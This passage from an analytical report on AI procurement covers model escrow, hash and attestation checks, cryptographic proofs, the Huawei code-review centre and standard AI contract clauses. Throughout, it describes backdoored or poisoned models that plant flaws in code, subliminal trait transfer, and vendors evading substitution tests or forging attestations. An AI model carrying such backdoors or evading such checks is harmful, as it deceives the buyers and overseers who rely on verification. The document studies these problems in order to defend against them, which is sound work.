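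In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court disagreed with *Lubrizol*'s reasoning and held that a debtor's rejection of a contract does not take back rights already granted. Section 365(n) remains useful because it also obliges the trustee to hand over the licensed intellectual property. But it covers only what existed on the day of the bankruptcy filing, and the trustee does not have to fix or improve it. A model's licensee would keep that version, but the trustee would not have to train it further.

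Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) advises customers to make sure that they have a licence, but an AI buyer's contract for access to a hosted model may not grant one over the weights. The material must also count as intellectual property. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, since no person wrote them, so trade-secret law is the safer basis. The Senate committee's bill separately listed "confidential research or development information", which would have suited training logs and test results, but Congress left that category out of the final text.

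### What a model deposit would contain

Ryan and Sweet (2024), in *Software Escrow*, argue that a language model is code running on a computer, so an escrow agreement can cover its code and data. That is true of the software that trains and runs the model. But training a model again on the same data usually produces different weights, whereas recompiling source code produces much the same program. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) traces such differences to the hardware, where tiny variations in arithmetic accumulate over a training run. A model retrained from the deposited code and data would therefore be similar to the original but might have different hidden behaviour, so the deposit has to include the weights as well.

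| Item | Use after the supplier fails | What it could show about hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the same model | Whether the behaviour is in the model itself |
| Inference code, the software that runs the weights | Running it in the same way | Whether the software changed answers or sent requests to another model |
| System prompts | Keeping its manner and tasks | Instructions that the buyer never saw |
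| Filters on inputs and outputs | Keeping the same safeguards | Topics or answers that the seller suppressed |
| Fine-tuning data | Adapting a replacement | Poisoned or slanted examples |
| Training records | Updating the model | Who ran each stage, and on which data |
| Evaluation results | Checking that a replacement is as good | What the seller had noticed, and when |

Escrow agents now offer parts of this. Escode lists weights, training settings, hardware requirements and descriptions of how the training data is structured, but not the data itself. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* starts at $599 a month and covers models, their deployment settings, prompts and workflows, with daily updates. From $1,019 a month, the customer also gets up to four test rebuilds a year. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* suggests extra release events for AI, such as a steep price rise, the withdrawal of a model version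 or a lasting decline in performance. Neither company lists suspected tampering as a release event. Both list material breach, which would cover tampering only if the seller had promised in the contract that there was none.

The largest gap is the weights of the best-known models. Codekeeper lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the model platforms it supports, but explains further down the page that nobody can deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. The customer can deposit its access details, prompts, settings, and any fine-tuned versions it owns. An agency that put Devin into escrow on these terms would have a record of how the product called its models, and perhaps access keys that stop working once the developer withdraws those models. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) describes moving a proprietary model elsewhere as often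 unrealistic, and recommends that customers instead obtain system instructions, test results, logs and their own fine-tuning data. The advice is about changing vendors, but someone investigating a suspicious answer would want much the same material.

Makers of voting machines had a similar problem in 2005, when North Carolina required them to put their code in escrow. Diebold argued that it could not hand over code belonging to other companies. It had to withdraw from the procurement, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that had sued over the state's certification of the company. The state let the remaining vendors name where the owners of third-party code had deposited it, according to eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. A company that builds on someone else's model could likewise point to the developer's deposit, if the developer had made one.

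Even a complete deposit may be of little use to a buyer that cannot run it. One contributor to ACC's *Placing SaaS Escrow*, a discussion among in-house lawyers, refuses escrow requests because hardly any customer could run a full copy of the company's hosted product. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) notes that the most capable models usually need data-centre hardware. Codekeeper will keep a failed provider's rented servers and connections running for an agreed period, from $1,799 a month. This could work well when the provider is a small AI company that rents its computing power.

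Model escrow would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, reportedly because of a US export-control directive. Jordaan presents the shutdown as an argument for AI escrow, but by Codekeeper's own account its vault could not have held those weights. An order restricting who may use a model would presumably apply to a released copy too. Customers could have recovered only their prompts and workflows, for use with another model.

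A buyer that downloads an open-weight model avoids much of this. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes companies adding open-weight models alongside hosted ones as usage fees rise. Such a buyer already has the weights and can keep a dated copy of every version without an escrow agent.

### A sealed copy as evidence

Escrow protects the buyer against losing the product, but not against a backdoor in it, because a perfect deposit would reproduce the backdoor exactly. At the highest level of verification in Codekeeper's guide, its engineers check that the models load, the prompts work and the workflows run. A coding assistant that plants flaws in federal software would pass these checks, and a copy rebuilt from the deposit would also pass them and keep planting flaws.

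The parties also need an exact copy if they later disagree about what the model did. By the time an agency finds a pattern of flaws in code written in March, the vendor may have replaced the model twice. Without the March version, nobody can test whether the model caused the pattern.

California already uses escrow for voting software. After the state approves a voting system, the federal Election Assistance Commission or the laboratory that tested the system must send an exact copy of its source code directly to the escrow facility, so the vendor cannot substitute a cleaner version. State officials can open the deposit during an investigation, or to verify that the software on a machine is identical to the approved version. Under the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, nobody may alter deposited code once a county has used it in an election, and the facility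 must keep it for at least as long as other records of that election. The vendor and the escrow company may not hold financial interests in each other. The escrow company does not have to verify the contents, which matters less when the copy comes from a testing laboratory. According to the Commission, such a laboratory checks that the source code has not changed since its review, then builds the software itself on a wiped computer.

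That check uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. An AI developer could deposit only the hash and keep the weights itself. This would cost almost nothing and create no extra copy that could be stolen, but the developer could later say that it had lost the file, so the contract would have to treat failure to produce a matching file as a breach. Storing the weights is easy, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

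#### Linking the copy to the answers

An escrowed copy of a model is of little use as evidence unless it matches the model the buyer actually used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, includes a simple check for developers that rent their servers. The hosting company compares the hash of the approved weights with the hash of the weights the developer installs. The proposal offers no good solution for cases where the developer runs its own hardware and nobody else has the final weights.

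Cryptography may let a buyer check that the vendor used the model it registered. *VRMaaS* (2026) deals with reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The provider registers a *commitment* to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that also lets it prove individual values later, and supplies a proof that a given result came from those weights. It cannot attach that proof to a different registered model without breaking the cryptography. The proof would not show whether the model was free of backdoors.

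Full proofs for large models require a lot of computation, so other methods check the details only when somebody disputes an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one such method, for two parties who claim different outputs for the same input. Each party commits to a record of every intermediate value. They narrow the disagreement down to one node of the network, and a referee recomputes that node from the values and weights feeding into it. For a network of 2<sup>40</sup> nodes, roughly a trillion, 40 halvings are enough to isolate one. The method assumes that both parties know the whole model. A buyer of a hosted model does not, so the escrow agent or an outside examiner would have to take the buyer's place.

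*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), a paper on trading systems, describes an arrangement that might better suit a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. The weights are stored in encrypted form, and each member of a committee holds part of the key. When someone challenges a result, the committee reruns the model and signs a statement on whether the new result matches the original. The buyer never sees the weights but has to trust the committee.

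An examiner can rerun a language model under the original conditions only if the vendor or the buyer logged the full input, including the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the settings in force at the time. Most services also pick words with some randomness, so a particular flawed program may never appear again. An examiner can allow for this by running the test many times. Suppose the sealed March version writes exploitable code in 400 of 1,000 runs with the suspected trigger and in 10 of 1,000 without it. That would be strong evidence of a backdoor even if none of the runs reproduced the agency's original file.

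#### Release on suspicion

Ordinary release terms suit this badly. Under Virginia's clause, a breach releases the deposit, but if the seller denies the breach, the agent will probably wait for a ruling, and the buyer may need the deposit to win that ruling. A contract could instead require release when the buyer gives written reasons for suspicion, such as a set of similar flaws. The deposit would go to an examiner named in advance, who would answer agreed questions and return it. The seller could ask an arbitrator to stop the examination, but only within a few days. Because a well-hidden backdoor gives no cause for suspicion, the buyer should also be able to order an occasional comparison between the sealed model and the live one without giving reasons, as California's officials can.

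The licence needs to change too. Terms that permit only internal support would arguably bar the examiner from searching for a backdoor and the buyer from using the findings in court. The retention period should match the time limit for claims, which for a breach of warranty on goods is normally four years from delivery under US sales law. An agent that keeps only the latest version, which is all a buyer needs for continuity, would discard the evidence long before then. Codekeeper comes closest to offering this service. It argues that escrow keeps old model versions and configurations available for audits of AI decisions, but it does not include such an audit among its suggested release events.

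The sealed copy's usefulness to the buyer depends on what the seller promised. If the warranty is absolute, the examiner can prove a breach from the copy alone. If the seller promised only to run named checks and report the results, the examiner can repeat the checks on the same version and see whether the reported results were plausible. If the warranty covers only what the seller knew, the deposit would also have to include the training records and internal test results.

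With enough records, an auditor might find the point in training where the tampering happened. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method in which the auditor repeats the training and compares hashes of the weights at successive stages to find the first step where the two runs differ. The hashes match only if both runs produce identical numbers, so the trainer has to record how it rounded them. Repeating a leading model's full training would cost far too much for a contract dispute, but repeating a short fine-tuning run could be affordable.

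## Code review by buyers and governments, from 1984

A buyer with enough leverage can ask to read a product's source code before buying, without waiting for a dispute, and several governments have done so since 2003. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had already explained in 1984 why reading the source code would not be enough to show what the product does.

A *compiler* translates source code into object code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture on receiving computing's Turing Award, Thompson described altering a compiler so that it mistranslated the program that checks passwords, which then accepted a password Thompson knew as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, so Thompson made the compiler insert the alteration whenever it compiled itself, and then deleted it from the source.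 A reviewer could then read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. The attackers who put a backdoor into SolarWinds' updates used a simpler version of his compiler attack. Their program ran on the company's build server and swapped in an altered file during compilation, so SolarWinds' programmers saw only clean source code.

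### Microsoft and Kaspersky

Microsoft began showing governments the source code of Windows, free of charge, in January 2003 under its Government Security Program. Russia, NATO and China were among the first to sign. Officials could read the code online and visit Microsoft's headquarters to question its engineers, and the company later opened reading rooms in Brussels, Singapore, Beijing and elsewhere. A government that only read the code still had to trust that Microsoft had compiled the government's copies of Windows from the same files.

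Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, went further because it was under more pressure. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its products. The next year Kaspersky opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich, where customers and regulators could read its code, examine its updates, and recompile the code to compare the result with the released program.

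In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned new sales of Kaspersky's software, and from that September it also banned updates. Its main concern was that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to misuse software that has deep access to a computer and updates itself constantly. A review of the current code cannot rule out a harmful update later. Around the time the ban on updates took effect, Kaspersky's program replaced itself with another company's antivirus software on many American customers' computers, which surprised a good number of them.

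### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain tried inspection on a much larger scale. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, became an important supplier there after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to look for vulnerabilities in its products. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the centre's primary obligation was to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Its managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

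In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised this as a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ run the centre instead, as The Register (2013) reported. After a review, the National Security Adviser decided that the reviewers should remain Huawei employees. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) gives the reasons. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated outsiders' access to the code, and GCHQ might have exposed taxpayers to liability by placing itself between Huawei and its customers. An AI developer that licenses its training data could raise the first objection too.

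The government set up an Oversight Board in 2014 as a compromise. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Government departments, BT and Vodafone also had seats. Each year the government paid Ernst & Young to audit whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. GCHQ, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), assessed the technical work, which the audit did not cover.

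By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. They could examine Huawei's source code and hardware, build copies of customers' networks and question Huawei's engineers. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) counted 39 product evaluations in 2018 and several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The centre normally reported its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei details of a nationally significant flaw, and did so in 2019.

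#### Matching the reviewed code to the equipment

For years the reviewers could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks. They wanted to establish *binary equivalence*, meaning that object code compiled from the reviewed source matched the object code in use, apart from explainable differences. The board's reports record slow progress.

| Year of the work | What the centre could establish |
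|---|---|
| 2011 | Nothing, because Huawei's head office was sending only part of the source code |
| 2017 | Huawei had resent all the code, and every new package was larger than before. One of four pilot products compiled repeatably |
| 2018 | No phone company could install that version, and checks on the other three were unfinished |
| 2019 | Eight product builds matched |
| 2020 | Eight builds met the test, and Huawei promised the same for all official UK releases from December |

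Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools produced different output from the same source. It also supplied different versions of a product to different customers, so in 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) welcomed the eight matches but noted that Huawei had achieved them through a "bespoke project" rather than its normal build process, so the NCSC doubted they would last.

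In 2015 the board was satisfied that the centre was meeting its obligations and that any risks were sufficiently mitigated. Its *Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance", partly because nobody could trace the reviewed source code to the installed product. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, commented that much of the testing might therefore be irrelevant to the equipment in use. This seems too harsh for ordinary flaws, since the centre found hundreds and Huawei fixed serious ones in British networks. But the criticism is fair for backdoors, because anyone planting one would put it in code that the reviewers did not receive.

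The reviewers mostly found poor engineering. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four versions. Some developers had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the code look compliant, and the HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that they were hiding bad practice. The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) announced that the board's report "attests" that its equipment has no backdoors. The board had made no such finding, and it would have been hard to make one because the reviewed code might have differed from the code in use. A buyer that negotiates an audit right may want to limit how the seller can advertise the result.

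The arrangement also depended on events outside the buyer's control. US trade sanctions on Huawei covered the centre too, so it moved to a new company in November 2020 to keep working. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The government had decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC's concern was that the sanctions would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products, not that the centre had found a backdoor.

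City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* noted that, nearly two years after the 2021 report, the government had not published another. More recently, the government has sought broader powers to exclude suppliers. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes late amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers restrict risky technology providers.

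### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds address the problem that held up the Banbury centre. A build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the program. Developers make this possible by fixing the versions of their tools, removing dates and file paths from the output, and processing files in a set order. A buyer can then compile the reviewed code and check whether the result has the same hash as the delivered program. Volunteers have made most packages reproducible in Debian, a large free operating system.

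The compiler could still be untrustworthy, as in Thompson's lecture. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation addressed this with a method called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the source corresponds to the suspect compiler, the final output is identical to that compiler. An attacker could defeat the test only by also tampering with the second compiler in a compatible way. Thompson's conclusion was therefore too pessimistic, although the method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source.

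A reproducible build shows that a product matches its source code, but reviewers still have to find anything harmful in that source. In 2024 a developer noticed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. The attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in a build script that appeared in the release package but not in the public code repository. Rebuilding the program from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor.

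### What a model has in place of source code

| Software | Closest equivalent in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code and settings | A reviewer can read them all and still not know how the model will behave |
| Compilation | The training run | It can cost millions of dollars, and a repeat usually gives different weights |
| Object code | The weights, with the system prompt, filters and the software that runs them | Nobody can reliably translate the weights back into readable instructions |
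| Proof that source and product match | Proof that the training record produced these weights | Affordable for small models or short stretches of training |
| Proof that the reviewed product is the one in use | Proof that the vendor's server runs the examined weights | The buyer of a hosted model never receives a file to compare |

The first row matters most for hidden behaviour. A competent reviewer who finds a password check with a secret exception in source code knows what it does. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that training data can be much less revealing. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that did not fit the required format. After they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally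 failed when the two models came from different base models, so a reviewer would have to know where the data came from as well as what was in it. As with Thompson's compiler, the trait passed through material that looked clean.

A buyer therefore needs to know both whether somebody has examined a model properly and whether the vendor supplies that same model. The second is much easier for the vendor to promise, because it controls its own servers. It can warrant, without a knowledge qualifier, that it serves the weights with a stated hash under a stated system prompt. The warranty would not cover a backdoor already in those weights, but it would stop the vendor from passing an audit with one model and delivering another.

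For downloaded models, the buyer can check this with little effort, using a hash or digital signature from the developer. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk of skipping this check. It edited an open-weight model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real developer's. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test.

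### Testing whether an API serves the promised model

Most buyers reach a hosted model through an *API*, which lets their software send requests to the vendor's servers. The vendor might substitute a smaller model, or a *quantised* copy that stores each weight with fewer digits, because both are cheaper to run. The buyer may not notice, since answers vary between requests anyway.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to an API and to a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. This shows that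 products sold under the same model name can differ, but not that 11 companies cheated, since some of the differences may have come from quantisation or software errors.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) assumed a less honest vendor, who could use a quantised copy of the model, send only some requests to a cheaper one, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model. Methods that relied on the text of the answers did badly against these tactics. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word worked better, but many vendors reveal few or none of them.

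These methods also need a reference copy, which the buyer of a proprietary model does not have. The buyer can at best compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, or with those of the same model sold through another company. An auditor or escrow agent holding the weights could run the full comparison.

Even a perfect comparison of ordinary answers would probably miss a backdoor. If one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger, a buyer who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Substitution tests work well for catching a vendor that saves money on every request but poorly for catching one that has changed the model for a single purpose.

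### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues suggested that special hardware was a more promising route. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip records the program's hash when it starts and signs a statement using a key the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes the model's weights before loading them, the buyer can check the signature and compare both hashes with those of the version an auditor examined.

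Nvidia has offered this feature on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, and in most published benchmarks it slows language models by less than 10 per cent. Apple uses a similar arrangement for the servers that handle AI requests from its phones. It publishes a log of the software those servers may run, and a phone sends data only to a server that attests to running software in the log. This is the closest large-scale counterpart to binary equivalence for a hosted model, although Apple designs both the phones and the servers, and most AI vendors do not control both ends in this way.

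The main weakness is that the vendor or its cloud provider physically holds the machine. In October 2025 researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations for recent Intel processors, and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection. The chip makers consider physical attacks outside the scope of these features. If the buyer is worried about the vendor itself, this suggests that the procurement contract should have a third party host the machines, or at least inspect them.

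The buyer also has to check what the attestation covers. A vendor could truthfully attest to the weights while a program outside the protected area adds a system prompt or diverts some requests to another model.

### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from the registered weights without requiring the buyer to trust a chip. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The model itself does the same computation in a few seconds at most. A buyer could reasonably ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random, but proving every line of code that an assistant writes would take more computation than any vendor could provide. The 2026 method that resolves a disputed answer by recomputing a single step avoids most of this computation.

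*TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong and colleagues, describes a check that needs less computation, for a referee who holds the weights. The vendor saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal activity, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words) generated. The referee runs the finished answer through the model and compares fingerprints. In the paper's tests, the method reliably detected a different model, an altered prompt or a change in numerical precision. It would suit an escrow agent well and could reveal an undisclosed change to the system prompt. The method cannot be used if the developer refuses to deposit its weights with anyone.

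Proving how a developer trained a model takes far more computation. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A language model with 10 billion weights is a thousand times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed a method that needs less computation, in which the trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals and a verifier reruns a few stretches of the training chosen from the record. Fang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed this check.

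A complete proof of training would show only that the developer ran a stated program on stated data. The proof would still be valid if the data included 250 poisoned documents. It would be more useful in a dispute over what the seller knew, because a developer that commits to its training data and records before the sale cannot replace them undetected after a customer finds a backdoor.

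## The first standard clauses for buying AI, 2018 to 2025

Britain put 38 security-cleared staff to work on Huawei's code. City councils and other public bodies with less leverage could not do that, so they began to write standard clauses for AI contracts, and the EU based its own on Amsterdam's. The drafters mainly worried about discrimination and about officials who could not explain a decision to the person it affected. Hidden behaviour in models was not yet a common concern, but some of the clauses would cover it.

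### Amsterdam's clauses

Amsterdam used algorithms to check parked cars and detect rubbish in the streets. At a webinar hosted by the European Commission (2021), the technology lawyer Jeroen Naves explained that the city wanted special purchasing terms because the highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that public bodies must be able to explain how an algorithm reached a particular result. A city that buys its algorithms often needs the supplier's help to do that. Naves (2023), in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the clauses to 2018, while NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* dates the start of the work to late 2019. A draft in the city's tender papers mentions purchasing terms registered in May 2020, which fits the later date better.

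That draft, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, applies to software the city uses to make or prepare decisions about people and businesses, investigate fraud, or make decisions about its own staff. It would not normally cover a coding assistant.

The city can ask for three kinds of information. *Procedural transparency* covers how the supplier developed the system, the categories of data it used, the risks it identified and what it did about them. The city may publish all of this. *Technical transparency* includes the source code and development data, but the city may demand it only for an audit. *Explainability* requires the supplier to help the city show the key factors behind an individual decision and "the changes to the input that must be made" to get a different one.

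The draft protects trade secrets by requiring the city to keep confidential audit material secret and destroy it afterwards, unless the law or a dispute requires otherwise. A supplier that does not want the city to hold its source code can give the code to an independent auditor the city chooses, if the supplier pays the extra cost.

The city may audit once a year, interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. It pays for the auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for some of the work, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a serious breach. It may publish the conclusions even where they relate to confidential material.

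These are strong rights for a city, but they suit a scoring formula better than a large trained model. The definition of technical transparency lists the source code, the data and the reasons for choosing a model and its parameters, but not the weights. An auditor who wanted white-box access to look for a backdoor would have to argue successfully that the list is only illustrative. The duty to explain individual results is also hard to perform. With a formula, the supplier can work out which inputs would have changed the outcome. A language model may answer differently whenever someone rewords the question, so a truthful list of such changes could be endless and still omit a backdoor's trigger. During the contract the supplier must provide this explanation, not just try to, and a company selling a language model could hardly promise that honestly.

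### The EU model clauses

Naves then combined Amsterdam's clauses with the duties in the EU's draft AI Act. The Commission's network for public buyers published the result in September 2023 and updated it in March 2025, after the EU had adopted the Act. According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the package has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. *High-risk* uses are those where EU lawmakers thought errors could seriously harm people, such as hiring, deciding on benefits and some police work. The clauses are optional. Buyers who use them attach them to an ordinary contract, which must cover payment and liability.

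The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to deliver the system with technical documentation that lets the buyer or a third party judge whether it meets the clauses. The documentation must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the supplier changed them, where the training data came from, and the tests, with signed and dated reports. Under terms like these, customers of the coding assistant Cursor would have learned about the Chinese model it was built on. The supplier must also test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's environment.

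Separate instructions for use must include "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The September 2023 draft had "clearly known or foreseeable", which gave a supplier more room to say it had been only vaguely aware of a problem.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, who works on procurement law at the University of Bristol, called the 2025 update "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* and found little in it beyond closer references to the Act. This is mostly fair, but the update gives buyers more paperwork about the supplier's procedures and less help with a particular suspicious answer than the September 2023 draft did. The 2023 draft required the supplier to help explain individual results, including which changes to the input would have led to a different one. The 2025 version made the whole duty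 to explain individual decisions optional and dropped the part about changed inputs. Quality management and a conformity assessment, in which the supplier checks its system against the clauses, were optional in 2023 and became standard in 2025.

The definition of a *substantial modification* also became narrower and now excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its first conformity assessment. A supplier that lists regular replacement of the underlying model as a planned change might never have to repeat the assessment. Still, the clauses define the AI system to include new versions, and the supplier must keep it compliant until the contract ends, so the supplier's obligations are not limited to the model as it stood at signing.

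The audit terms largely follow Amsterdam's. The buyer may audit once a calendar year or after a substantial modification, itself or through an independent auditor, and can interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. The buyer pays the auditor, and pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit reveals a breach. The terms leave out Amsterdam's secrecy rules and its option of giving source code only to an outside auditor, so the parties have to write such protection into the main contract. If they forget, a supplier worried about its trade secrets will probably resist an audit more.

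### The Society for Computers and Law's two versions

The Society for Computers & Law, which had discussed time bombs in 2003, published *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* in 2023. It contains sample terms for commercial contracts under English law, with a version that favours the supplier of an off-the-shelf product beside one that favours the customer of a made-to-order system. The differences between the two versions show how much the terms depend on bargaining power.

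The pro-customer version includes a warranty that the AI system contains "no viruses, disabling code" or malicious software. In the pro-supplier version, the supplier warrants only that it took reasonable steps against any virus that could stop the whole system from working for a sustained period. A backdoor leaves the system working, so this second warranty would not cover one even if the supplier had planted it.

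The pro-customer definitions also help answer the argument that weights are data, not code. They define "software" to include any changes that result from the system "learning or developing parameter values" after installation. The drafters wanted to settle who owns what the model learns from a customer's data, but the same definition applies to the malicious-code warranty. A customer could extend it to values learned before installation, when most tampering would happen.

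The supplier's version of the clause on updates lets the supplier change the system "without giving notice". The customer's version bars updates that reduce performance and includes an optional term requiring the supplier to keep a stated number of earlier versions, log the main differences and return to an earlier one on request, so that a bad update can be undone. The stored versions could also serve as evidence, as a sealed copy in escrow would.

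The customer's version requires the supplier to keep records of training and testing. Under an unusual optional term, if a record is missing, a court presumes the facts it would have proved against the supplier, unless the supplier disproves them. The customer must still prove that the breach caused its loss. The drafters took the presumption from an EU expert group on liability. It would work well alongside a warranty limited to what the supplier knew, because such a warranty gives a dishonest supplier a reason to lose its records.

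The audit terms are much less detailed. In the pro-customer version, the parties must cooperate in an audit in circumstances "defined in Schedule", but the schedule is blank, so whoever uses the clauses has to decide who audits, what access they get and who pays. In the pro-supplier version, the supplier audits the customer to check that the customer is using the product within its licence. The notes suggest protecting sensitive explanations of how the system works with extra confidentiality terms, or holding the explanations in escrow until a regulator or an affected person requires them.

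### Australia's clauses and a form for US local governments

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published model clauses on 17 March 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* describes them as a wider version of an earlier set. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a guide from the government's legal service, explains that the clauses cover consultants who use AI in their work and suppliers who build an AI system for an agency.

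A consultant needs the agency's approval to use AI, must check the output and must keep detailed records. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that the duty to hand over those records on request lasts only while the consultant is using AI for the job. An agency that becomes suspicious a year later may have no right to them unless it extends the clause.

Agencies can also require the seller to keep listed AI systems, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, out of its whole supply chain. Such a ban is easier to check than a promise about behaviour, but it depends on the seller finding out what its suppliers use.

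A seller building a system for an agency must ensure that training, testing and monitoring identify hallucinations, any output that may lead to discrimination or bias, and *model drift*, which usually means that a model gets worse as conditions change. Taken literally, this makes the seller responsible for whatever its tests miss. How the seller should make the system explainable depends on the agency's statement of requirement.

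The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is for ready-made cloud products and has terms on audits, harmful code and information about the underlying model. An audit of the seller's records about the AI system is optional. Under another term, conditions that an employee accepts by clicking "I agree" have no effect, so a seller cannot use them to disclaim what it promised in the contract.

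In the United States, the city of San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 for local and state governments that buy AI. Vendors complete the coalition's AI FactSheet, a short form covering the system's purpose, training and testing data, performance, any bias the vendor knows about, and the conditions in which the system works badly. The form resembles the disclosure schedule described earlier, and a small town can use it without a lawyer. It gives the buyer no right to check the answers, so any audit right has to come from the contract.

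| | Amsterdam | EU, high-risk (2025) | Society for Computers and Law, pro-customer | Australia (2025) | GovAI FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | On request, with source code and data for audits | Detailed file at delivery | User manual, and source code of made-to-order parts | Records of AI use, and whatever the agency specifies | Short form |
| Explaining a result | Key factors, and what would change the result | Optional | Logic of the output and main features behind it | Set by the agency | General description |
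| Testing | Part of risk management | Before delivery, against agreed thresholds | Set in a schedule, plus tests for discrimination | For bias, hallucinations and drift | Vendor reports its own |
| Changes | Supplier that runs the system reports new risks | New versions must comply | No loss of performance, optional return to an old version | Continued monitoring | Depends on the contract |
| Audit | Yearly, by the city or its auditor, with access to staff and premises | The same, and after a substantial modification | Left to a schedule | In the contract template | None |
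| Cost of audit | City, with no fee to a supplier in serious breach | Buyer, with no fee to a supplier in breach | Left to a schedule | In the contract template | None |
| Trade secrets | Secrecy, destruction, or an outside auditor for source code | Left to the main contract | Confidentiality terms or escrow suggested | In the contract template | Vendor chooses what to write |

### What the EU AI Act requires sellers to tell buyers

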